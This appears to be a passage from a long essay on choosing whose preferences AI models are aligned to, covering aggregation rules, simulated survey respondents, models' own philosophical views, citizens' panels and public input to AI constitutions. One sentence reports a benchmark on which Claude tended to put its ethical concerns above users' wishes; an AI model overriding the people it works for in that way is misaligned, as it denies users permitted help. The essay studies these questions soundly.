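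Wojtowicz and colleagues compromise between the majority and the worst-off group by maximising total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. They treat the max-min rule as one case of this. In the meat example, a developer could guarantee each side its preferred answer at least 30% of the time, leaving the majority with 70%. A guarantee of zero would give the majority everything, and a guarantee of 50% would give the max-min result. Setting the guarantee makes the moral choice explicit, but the developer still has to estimate each person's or group's preferences.

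They also examine random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. In the 60–40 sample, it gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, and nobody can gain by misreporting their views. A developer worried about activists among the annotators might therefore prefer it to the Borda count.

#### Different answers for different groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model to vary its answers according to the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. They measure its performance for a group by distortion, which is the satisfaction that the best fixed mix of answers would give the group, divided by the satisfaction that the model gives it. A distortion of 1 means that no fixed mix would have served the group better.

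Their method guarantees, with enough data, that distortion will not exceed a certain limit for any group on the list:

distortion ≤ (k / 2) × (e^k + 1) / (e^k − 1)

The number k describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is about 1.08 when k is 1 and about 5 when k is 10. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because someone who always picks the better answer doesn't show how much better it is. Brodkey and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this limit in the worst case, but that a group whose members share a favourite answer can do much better.

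A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's size.

Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup does not affect anyone else's. A model that told vegetarians that eating meat is wrong and cattle farmers that it is permissible would satisfy both groups, but only by repeating their own opinions back to them. This approach also could not produce a single menu for a hospital that serves both.

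#### Who defines the groups

There is still little evidence that these methods would help real minorities. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that averaging systematically serves minority groups worse, but left testing on preference data from deployed systems to future work. Most of the experiments above used simulated people whose groups the researchers already knew.

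With real annotators, the developer has to decide what makes people a group. Sorting them by demographic traits would put vegetarians and cattle farmers of the same age and sex together. Sorting them by their choices avoids that, but the result depends on how many groups the developer allows. Suppose some annotators accept all meat, some accept it only from animals that lived well, and some reject it entirely. If the developer allows two groups, the software will put the people in the middle with whichever side their choices resemble more, which may depend on how many prompts mention factory farms. A max-min rule would then protect those two groups, and nobody would check how the people in the middle fared.

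## Whether models reproduce the experts they are told to represent

A developer who cannot recruit 100 applied ethicists might have a language model play them. The developer describes a person, such as a professor in Texas who specialises in applied ethics, and tells the model to answer a survey as that person would. After many such descriptions, the developer treats the replies as a sample. Researchers call this silicon sampling, and they call each described person a simulated respondent. The method is cheap and quick, and researchers already rely on it. For example, most of the tests of training methods for divided groups used simulated people.

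Interest grew after Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3, told to answer as particular Americans, reproduced the correlations among their political attitudes. The same year, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models with the US public on 1,498 Pew survey questions. For each question, they measured how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the public's. The models differed systematically from the public and leaned liberal. Those models are long out of date, but many later studies also compare answers one question at a time.

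A simulation can fail in three ways, and comparing answers question by question detects only two of them. The average can be wrong, for instance if too many simulated philosophers object to eating meat. The answers can also vary too little, as when every simulated member of a divided group gives the same middling answer.

These comparisons don't detect when a model combines views in ways the experts don't. Suppose half of philosophers think that fish are conscious and object to eating them, while the other half do neither. A simulation that draws the two answers separately will get both percentages right. But half of its simulated philosophers will either object to eating fish they consider unconscious or have no objection to eating fish they consider conscious, and no real philosopher in this example holds either combination of views.

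### Simulating 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, looked for all three failures. They collected the public PhilPeople profiles of 277 philosophers, with their answers to the 100 questions of the PhilPapers Survey. Each prompt gave a model one philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but not the name, and asked for a position on one question. Shi and Haupt tested six models, plus a version of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, that they had trained on philosophers' answers.

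They scored each answer as 0 (reject), 0.25 (lean against), 0.5 (agnostic), 0.75 (lean toward) or 1 (accept). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean score. The middle column below gives the strongest correlation between any item in a philosopher's profile and any view. The last column gives the share of variation in answers that falls along six lines of disagreement. A higher share means opinions follow fewer patterns.

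| Source of answers | Variance per question | Strongest profile–view correlation | Variation along six lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
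| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |

Every model produced less disagreement than the philosophers did. On ten of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for everyone it simulated.

Views were also closely linked to specialisms in the models' simulations. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason in the full PhilPapers Survey, but an average of 69 points more likely in the simulations. Some links look like word matches. GPT-5.1's strongest correlation was between philosophy of biology and the "biological view" of personal identity, on which a person survives as long as the same living organism does. Its next strongest was between logic and logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic.

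The models also predicted individual philosophers' answers poorly. On arguments for God's existence, the models' typical error was 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale. The philosophers' answers had a variance of 0.17, so predicting their average answer for everyone would have produced an error of only about 0.41. On whether other minds exist, where philosophers hardly disagree, the models' error was 0.11, compared with about 0.04 for the average answer. The profiles seem to have helped the models very little on these questions.

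Shi and Haupt did the extra training using direct preference optimisation on 3,434 pairs of answers, each containing a philosopher's actual position and its opposite. They report that this improved the correlations between questions but made the answers less diverse. Entropy, a measure of variety that is zero when everyone gives the same answer, fell from 0.662 to 0.605, and on 15 questions all the simulated philosophers now agreed.

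The training brought the overall mix of strong and weak correlations about 60% closer to the human one. But when the correlations are compared pair by pair, such as the one between physicalism and atheism, the match with the human ones rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, where 1 would be a perfect match. The trained model therefore had correlations of roughly the right sizes, but mostly between the wrong pairs of questions. One would expect preference training that favours majorities to cause the loss of variety, though Shi and Haupt point out that overfitting or too little data could also explain it.

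### Problems with the comparison

The weak match between the models' correlations and the philosophers' is not good evidence that the models link views wrongly. The philosophers had answered only 19.1% of the questions, or about 19 answers each and 53 philosophers per question. If they skipped questions independently, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair. Correlations from so few people are mostly noise, so even a perfect simulation would have matched them badly.

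Shi and Haupt assume that philosophers skip questions they have not thought about much, whatever their views. If so, those who answered probably held firmer opinions than those who did not, and firmer opinions increase the variance when people disagree. An even split between "accept" and "reject" has four times the variance of an even split between "lean toward" and "lean against". More than half of Qwen's answers were "lean toward", and more than half of Mistral's were "agnostic". The models' cautious answers may therefore explain some of the missing variance.

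North Americans made up 73.8% of the sample, compared with 50.4% of respondents to the full survey. This is less worrying for the main finding, because a more international group would probably have disagreed more and widened the gap. People who keep active public profiles may be unusual in other ways.

The most serious problem is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Shi and Haupt set it to 0 to separate what the models had learned from random variation. Each model therefore always gave its most probable answer, which removes disagreement even from a model that has learned the right percentages.

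Suppose a model has learned exactly the survey's shares for accepting meat-eating, 40.6% of applied ethicists and 55.1% of other philosophers, and is asked whether eating meat is permissible. At temperature 0, if the model can distinguish the philosophers only by specialism, every simulated applied ethicist will say no and everyone else will say yes. Applied ethicists are about an eighth of the total, so about 88% of the simulated profession will accept eating meat, instead of 53%. The gap between specialists and others will be 100 points instead of 14.5. The temperature setting therefore produces all three failures even though the model has no false information about philosophers.

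The same setting could explain many of the inflated correlations, but not the one about biology. In the full survey, only 19.1% of philosophers favoured the biological view of personal identity, while 43.7% favoured the psychological view. Among the 277, specialists in philosophy of biology were 11.4 points more likely than others to favour the biological view, which would still leave it well behind the psychological view. A model with accurate probabilities would therefore have simulated these specialists as favouring the psychological view. Several models chose the biological view instead, which suggests a stereotype, although fewer than five of the 277 philosophers specialised in the field.

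Shi and Haupt write in one version of the paper that such stereotypes partly drive the loss of variety, but in the abstract published in April 2026 they write only that the two are associated. The weaker wording is safer because a temperature of 0 can produce both the stereotypes and the loss of variety.

### The threefold exaggeration

Shi and Haupt report that the strongest correlation between a specialism and a view was 0.29 in the full PhilPapers Survey and 0.93 in GPT-5.1's answers, an exaggeration of about 3.2 times. But the survey's Appendix B lists a correlation of 0.48, between specialising in philosophy of religion and favouring an answer that appeals to design, which would make the exaggeration about 1.9 times.

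The survey's figures for theism also show that 0.29 is too low. With s the share of specialists who hold a view, n the share of other philosophers, w the specialists' share of the sample and p the overall share, the correlation is:

r = (s − n) × √(w(1 − w)) / √(p(1 − p))

Among philosophers who chose between theism and atheism, 77.8% of philosophers of religion are theists, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers and 22.0% overall. Philosophers of religion make up about 8% of this group, so the correlation between specializing in philosophy of religion and theism is about 0.40. GPT-5.1's correlation is 0.88, more than twice as strong, though Shi and Haupt treat it as a case where the model matched the human pattern. If philosophers of religion are 8% of the group, a correlation of 0.88 requires that fewer than 3% of other philosophers be theists, when the true figure is 17%. GPT-5.1 correctly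 represented most philosophers of religion as theists, but it seems to have represented hardly any other philosophers that way.

If GPT-5.1 is compared instead with the 277 philosophers, its strongest correlation is 0.93 and theirs is 0.57, an exaggeration of 1.6 times. That figure is also unreliable, because Shi and Haupt tested about 9,000 correlations, and with about 53 answers per question, the largest would be around 0.5 by chance alone. GPT-5.1 answered for many more people per question, so chance can't explain its 0.93. The models do exaggerate, probably by about two times for the strongest correlations, but nobody knows how much of this would remain at a normal temperature.

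### Other tests and newer models

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to simulate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. The real physicists and philosophers had rated 30 statements about science from 0 to 100, including "Electrons exist" and the claim that general relativity is a tool for prediction and does not reveal an underlying order of nature.

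The simulated averages were off by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, which Pizzochero and Dellaferrera consider a close match. For physicists, the error on individual statements ranged from 0.3 points (electrons) to 24.6 (general relativity as a tool). The model matched the spread of ratings much less closely. The standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, was about 15 points smaller for simulated physicists than for real ones, and 12 points smaller for philosophers. Human ratings were often scattered evenly or bunched at one end of the scale, while the model's ratings clustered around the middle of its range.

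The simulated respondents were also more consistent than the real ones. Those who agreed that physics describes reality were less likely than real respondents to also agree with statements that it is only a useful instrument. This may be partly because the model gave all 30 ratings in a single reply, so each rating could depend on the ones before it. The philosophers' prompts also stated each person's position in the debate, while the physicists' prompts included only their field and career details, so the similar accuracy for physicists is more impressive.

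Raising the temperature may not be enough to restore disagreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on artificial distributions and found that they could describe a distribution when asked, but their separate answers did not follow it. Step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem. A developer who wants to know how many applied ethicists accept eating meat may therefore get a better estimate by asking the model for a percentage than by simulating 100 ethicists and counting their answers.

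Conventional statistical predictions can lose variety too. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three language models some of each respondent's answers to a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict the rest. They were right 52% of the time on questions they had not seen, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical method trained on the same population. The conventional method's predictions also had too little spread. Any method that aims to be right about each person will tend to choose the common answer when it has little information. Drawing answers at random from the right distribution would restore the spread, but it would make the typical error for each person about 1.4 times as large as predicting the average for everyone.

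Shi and Haupt's models are no longer the newest. The nearest thing to a repetition on later ones uses the American public instead of philosophers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, published in October, took 100 questions from each of two large surveys and treated every person's full set of answers as a point. They then measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one:

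coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

To find people the simulation leaves out, they compared the distances at the 95th percentile, which only the most isolated 5% of people exceed. A gap of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as a second human sample would. For comparison, they built one simple generator that drew each answer separately from the human percentages, and another that also used the correlations between pairs of questions:

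| Generator | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Separate draws from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Draws that also use correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The models did worse than drawing every answer separately, even though separate draws ignore all links between a person's views. After the correction they did slightly better, so the links in their answers contain some information. Some models failed by producing only typical people, and others by producing people unlike anyone in the survey.

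The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the simple generators to the same people they used for the test. But the models ran at their normal settings, so a temperature of 0 cannot explain their lack of variety. Some results matched or beat separate draws with more reasoning, a full record of each simulated person's earlier answers, or a stronger model such as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no setting beat the generator that used correlations. The lack of variety that Shi and Haupt found is therefore probably real, even if their study overstates it.

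### What models answer as themselves

Most people who ask a chatbot about eating meat do not tell it to answer as an applied ethicist. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, put the PhilPapers questions to a range of models without asking them to represent anyone. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* quotes his finding that models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". The models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, while philosophers divide almost evenly. Freeborn hesitates to call these answers beliefs, since models often play a role and may change their answers under pressure.

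Informal tests of early 2026 models found the same uniformity on some questions. *LLMs Views on Philosophy 2026* (2026) ran the survey five times per model. No model ever chose not to flip the switch in the trolley problem or chose to push the man, although 13.3% of philosophers would not flip the switch and 22.0% would push the man. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), seven models from seven companies all took one box in Newcomb's problem, but only 31.2% of philosophers would. The test was small, and its author warns that the wording may have influenced the answers.

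The models do not seem to defer consistently to specialists. Their answer on meat is closer to that of applied ethicists than to that of the whole profession, but on Newcomb's problem they favor one-boxing, which fewer than a quarter of decision theorists who take a side choose. The explanations offered in the Newcomb post include that one-boxers may write more about the problem online, especially on forums such as LessWrong, that human raters may prefer one-boxing answers, and that one-boxing may be correct. If the first is right, the models' views in both cases may reflect who writes most about a question, whether or not those writers are specialists.

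The same may apply to the link Freeborn notices between models' views and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *The AIs Seem Like EAs* (2026) found a similar leaning when it asked seven models in May about giving and careers. On careers, though, the models gave conventional, noncommittal answers until the prompt told them to choose.

Models do not agree about everything. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark on which Claude tended to put ethical concerns above users' wishes, while Grok tended to obey. Tunguz's *Godless Hippies* reports that The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey and found that most favored self-expression, but that their answers differed widely. Perhaps models agree on well-known philosophical puzzles and disagree when a user's wishes conflict with a company's policy, but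 the methods of these tests differ too much to show whether this is true.

Agreement between models matters because a developer might consult several models to represent a divided profession. If seven models all take one box, their answers are not seven independent opinions, and a voting rule has no two-boxing votes to count.

### Which failure matters for which use

If a developer wants only to estimate how many philosophers accept eating meat, only the average matters. An error of eight or nine percentage points would be enough to reverse the small majority for eating meat among philosophers who take a side. The PhilPapers Survey already gives a better estimate, so simulation is most tempting for questions that no survey has covered, where nobody can check the result.

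When simulated respondents replace annotators, having too little variation in their answers does the most damage. Suppose 60% of real ethicists prefer one answer and the simulation raises this to 90%. A training method that preserves proportions will then preserve the incorrect 90%, and a rule that protects the worst-off group will not help if the simulation has left that group out. Ordinary preference training would have favoured the majority anyway, so the simulation mainly harms developers who are trying to avoid favouring the majority.

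Incorrect links between views matter when developers need to know which views go together. To decide whether a chatbot should recommend cell-grown meat, for example, a developer would want to know whether people who object to farming animals also object to growing their tissue. Methods that group annotators by their choices also depend on these links. If simulated philosophers of biology all hold the "biological" view, these methods may find a group that does not exist among real philosophers.

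Low spread across the whole group matters less when a model is predicting one particular philosopher's views, but the model then needs much richer information than a list of specialisms. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave the interviews to a model, which predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own. A two-hour interview with an ethicist would presumably reveal more than the ethicist's university and doctorate, although a developer who can interview the ethicist could also ask directly about eating meat.

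All three failures are tolerable when a developer is only testing a questionnaire. A simulated answer may reveal that "ordinary circumstances" is ambiguous even if no real philosopher would give that answer. But simulation cannot supply the views of the 77% of philosophers who did not complete the PhilPapers Survey, because the model would have to infer them from people who answered or published, and those people may think differently.

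## What would make the choice legitimate

Even if a model reproduced every philosopher's answers exactly, those philosophers might not represent anyone else. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several kinds of representation. A sample can represent a population by resembling it. People can also authorise someone to decide for them, as voters do when they elect a member of parliament, and later hold that person to account by voting them out. Someone can also represent others by looking after their interests and responding to their wishes, as a good lawyer does for a client.

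People can stand in one of these relations without the others. A parliament of elderly lawyers may have full authority even though it doesn't resemble the public. A random sample of citizens does resemble the public, but it has no authority until someone grants it some. Pitkin also saw that resemblance does not make anyone accountable, because people can be held to account for their actions but not their characteristics.

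The philosophers who completed the PhilPapers Survey resemble their profession fairly well, which is enough if a developer wants evidence of what philosophers think. But their colleagues did not authorise them and cannot dismiss them, and the respondents were not trying to serve their colleagues' interests, because the survey asked only for their own views. These facts matter if the developer claims that philosophers have decided, for example, how a chatbot should talk about meat.

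Respondents also consented to a fairly specific use of their answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, into synthetic preferences for training language models. The survey's respondents probably resemble the world's population better than any pool of crowdworkers does. But a woman who told an interviewer that religion was very important to her was describing herself. She might have answered differently if she had been told that her answer would affect how a machine talks to other people. Researchers often reuse survey data, and this seems harmless as long as the developer claims only to know what people think.

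Published authors have less claim to represent anyone. Nobody asked them to speak for their profession, and they aren't typical of it, since people who write about meat differ from those who don't. An ethicist who writes against factory farming may still represent animals by acting on their behalf. This is the main kind of representation open to animals and future people, who can't authorise anyone or hold anyone to account. Authors do answer to their colleagues, who publish replies. Those replies make papers a better source of arguments, but they don't let readers withdraw an author's influence on a model.

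Authority could also come from a state. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that a national model, such as one for Denmark, can have a democratic legitimacy that a company's model cannot. If a government in the United States instead tried to dictate the principles in companies' AI constitutions, the First Amendment would limit what it could do, as McMullan and Frazier (2026) point out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*

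### Lotteries, panels and juries

Several procedures could strengthen a sample's claim to represent people. Each leaves some decisions with the developer:

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they decide | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection with quotas | Volunteers whom a lottery picks to match a population | Which answers are better | The population, the quotas, the prompts and the training |
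| Deliberating panel | A similar group that meets and hears evidence | Recommendations or rules | The agenda and, unless the developer gives it up, the final decision |
| Explicit jury | Annotators whose judgments software predicts | Verdicts on outputs, through those predictions | The make-up of the jury |
| Public input to written principles | A recruited sample or volunteers | Which rules or answers they favour | The wording, the selection and the training |

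Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually fill them by lottery with quotas, a method known as sortition. They invite people at random, most of whom decline, and then draw a panel from the volunteers that matches the population on traits such as age and education. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of ten needs five graduates and five non-graduates. Each graduate then has about a 6% chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 25% chance. When the quotas cover many traits, one common method is to use the lottery that meets the quotas and makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible.

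In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this method to PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. For PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models, scored the replies and answered questions about themselves. Sana and colleagues trained copies of one model on four versions of these ratings: those from all 1,394 usable raters, those from the 230 raters whom PRISM marks as representative of the US, those from a panel of 145 drawn by lottery to match US adults, and those from all 1,394 again, weighted by each rater's chance of being drawn. GPT-5.2 then judged which copy's answers best fitted 75 principles that a sample of Americans had helped to write.

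The panel's model beat the one trained on everybody in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted version won only 52.0%. The difference is odd because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting people by their chance of selection gives the same training objective as a panel, averaged over many draws. If representativeness explained the panel's success, weighting should have captured much of it. But they trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Both small samples also did better than both large ones, so repeated training on fewer people may help by itself. As a partial check, they trained on the small samples for fewer steps, which narrowed the gaps a little without changing the order.

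The panel also represented Americans only loosely. It matched them on seven traits, including religion and marital status, but only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US group, so a British rater of the right age and education could stand in for an American. None of the members had agreed to be on a panel, because the lottery took place after PRISM had collected their ratings.

The 145 also never met, whereas a deliberating panel questions experts and argues before it decides. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. This independence would prevent a company from picking the members itself.

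After a weekend of deliberation with a farmhand and a food ethicist, panel members may no longer think like the rest of the public. Supporters want this change, because the panel then shows what the public might think if everyone had the same chance to learn. Deliberation is also a modest version of Yudkowsky's idealised views, with real people doing the reflecting. But someone has to set up the assembly before it can decide anything. Beltoft and colleagues accept this and ask founders to be honest about who is designing the process, what mandate they have and how they are held accountable.

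Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the composition of the sample explicit. The developer specifies a jury, say twelve people of whom six are women. The software fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts how each would judge a new online comment, and combines the predictions. When practitioners designed their own juries, 14% of the system's decisions changed. For questions about meat, a developer could seat four cattle farmers, four vegetarians and four other people, and critics could see that mix and object to it. But the jurors never judge the new case themselves, so the method has the same risks as simulated respondents.

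Quotas and juries both depend on knowing which traits matter. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) instead asked the annotators. Thirty crowdworkers judged the fairness of short texts, marked which parts of their background had felt relevant, highlighted the words that influenced them and explained how the two were connected. The relevant parts of their identity shifted from one text to another, which a fixed list of demographic traits can't show. An annotator who grew up on a dairy farm might find that this affects their judgment about cages but not about the climate.

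This procedure, called reflexive annotating, also changed some of the views it was meant to record, as some annotators reconsidered their judgments. The reflection could be emotionally demanding. The study was small, and people don't always notice what influences them. Its results may be most useful for choosing quotas, since they could show a developer that experience of farm work matters more than marital status.

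### Public input to written principles

The public can read and dispute a written set of principles. Beltoft and colleagues ask designers of public exercises to specify how much power they give people, using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation. At the bottom, organisers stage participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. In the middle, they consult people but do not have to follow their advice. At the top, citizens share or hold the power. The main exercises so far belong in the middle.

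Anthropic ran the first well-known exercise of this kind, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to Sana and colleagues, who took their 75 principles from this exercise. The researchers removed duplicates, favoured statements with support across the opinion groups the voting software found, and rewrote the results as a constitution.

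About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written itself. The researchers trained one model on each, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the model trained on the public version as performing equally well or even better. The exercise had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude models.

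OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, though about a third lived in the United States and all had to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses using its interpretation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, which the participants did not see. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

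The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which could make the Spec look closer to public opinion than its text is.

A researcher and a language model each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. There was a reasonable case for the review, since people who judge one reply at a time may not consider what happens when a model writes persuasive political messages for millions of users. But OpenAI kept a veto, and it acknowledges that it did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. Going back to the same people would have taken little effort and made the company a little more accountable.

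In January 2026 OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed record of what these people wanted. It contains about 15,000 criteria, some from OpenAI and some from participants, for good answers to 986 prompts, with participants' ratings of how much each criterion mattered. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time.

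The shorter version is easier to use but hides disagreement. One prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four criteria for that prompt include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which the parent may not believe. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their pool. They present the data as a way to study disagreement and did not use it to change a model in this work.

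Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries who described what they wanted from AI. These were users who had accepted an invitation, so people who avoid AI had no say. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), the company has also held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such discussions can bring up considerations that a survey would miss, such as a religious rule about slaughter, but taking part doesn't make a cleric a delegate for other believers.

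Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits contributors inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models, but describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's own vision for Claude. In Coyne's terms, the contributors supply evidence or extend the company's judgment, and the company keeps the authority.

### Giving more than one answer

A developer might try to avoid taking one side when people disagree. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues defined three ways of doing this in 2024, and *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) develops methods for them. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. It can give each answer as often as people in some population do, or it can adapt to a particular user's values.

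Presenting the range of reasonable views works well for the question about meat, since users can read the arguments and decide. But the developer has to say which views count as reasonable. Suppose the model includes any view held by at least 5% of a chosen group. If the group is US adults, the model would leave out the view that eating meat is wrong, because only 4% told Pew they held it. It would have to include that view if the group is philosophers. A rule based on the quality of arguments wouldn't depend on how many people hold a view, but someone would have to judge the arguments.

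Answering in proportion to people's views also requires choosing a population, and it is technically difficult. Sorensen finds that training models to follow instructions makes them worse at matching a spread of opinion, while pretrained models without this training match it better but are harder to use. His training method, Spectrum Tuning, improves both abilities. It can bring a model closer to a chosen distribution, but a developer would still have to decide whether 4% or nearly half of the answers should object to eating meat.

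Adapting to users requires deciding how finely to divide them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) describe a society by a set of value systems, which can range from one shared by everybody to one for each person. Using more value systems fits individuals better, but some of them may be nearly identical. They therefore measure how well each person's value system predicts that person's choices and how much the two most similar value systems disagree, which they tested on choices between train journeys. On moral questions, developers also need to limit which values they will adapt to. A developer who allows different answers for vegetarians and farmers will presumably not adapt answers to someone who enjoys torturing cats.

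Written principles can record disagreement too. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision contains a main text and one or more minority texts with the same standing. The same people draft all of them, so that the minority texts are as well written as the main one. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until someone uses the model, for instance because countries' laws conflict.

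When a model has to act, it often can't leave the question open. Suppose a model that manages a farm's records finds evidence of illegal cruelty. It either reports the evidence or doesn't, and if it only describes both views to the farmer, it hasn't reported it. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model can hand a contested decision to a human, which is often sensible. But the developer then has to choose the human, and the farmer, a vet and an inspector would probably decide differently.

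### A disclosure test

A developer who can't prove that one group is the right one can at least show how much the choice matters. A simple test has four steps:

1. Before collecting answers, name the target population and list other electorates that a reasonable critic might prefer.
2. Publish the sampling frame, each group's response rate, the weights and the aggregation rule.
3. Recompute the result for every electorate on the list.
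4. Flag each answer that changes.

The PhilPapers figures show how this could work. The percentages below leave out people who chose neither side, and the rule is that a majority wins:

| View | Specialists | Other philosophers | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is permissible | 40.6% | 55.1% | Yes |
| God exists | 77.8% | 17.0% | Yes |
| Push the man to save five | 24.2% | 29.4% | No |
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 22.7% | 46.1% | No |

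Reweighting can also give a developer reason to flag an answer. For example, the view that true contradictions are impossible lost its majority when Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for gender and specialism. A developer should also flag answers within a few points of the threshold, because nonresponse could have moved them across it.

The developer should compare finished models where possible, because preference training can exaggerate the differences between electorates, as it can on the topic of meat, and recomputed percentages would miss this. Sana and colleagues did roughly this when they trained one model under several electorates. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters put the electorates in the same order, which suggests that developers can use small models to check whether the choice matters. The differences grew with size, however, so a small model may understate them.

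Written criteria can make the test more precise. On the prompt from the parent, one version of GPT-5 met all four criteria and another met two. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing a disputed criterion, such as encouraging unconditional love, to see whether the ranking holds. Without that criterion, the first version still leads by three to two. If a critic also removes the criterion requiring conversation starters and a script, the two versions tie. The ranking therefore depends on those two criteria, which people can argue about more usefully than about a total score.

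A developer could still rig the test by listing only electorates that agree. Publishing the data, with names removed, would let outsiders add electorates of their own, and OpenAI has released the data from its exercise. But in a small group, a few traits may be enough to identify someone. The test also can't recover the views of people who were never in any sampling frame, such as the professor in Seoul who publishes only in Korean. An answer that is the same for every electorate may still be wrong, since all of them can share a prejudice.

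How to handle a flag depends on the question. A chatbot can present both sides of the argument about eating meat. If a model has to act, the developer could put the question to a deliberating panel, or choose an answer and name the groups that would have chosen differently.

### Cost, manipulation and minorities

Some of this work is slow and expensive, and developers may object to it for that reason. Arzberger and colleagues' annotators took 32 minutes on average, at £9 an hour, so each cost almost £5 for two rounds of judging. A global assembly would cost far more. But recounting an existing survey under different weights takes an analyst little time, and the results can show which questions deserve the expensive procedures. For example, if every plausible electorate gives the same answer on whether to push a man in front of a boxcar, it would be wasteful to convene a panel on that question.

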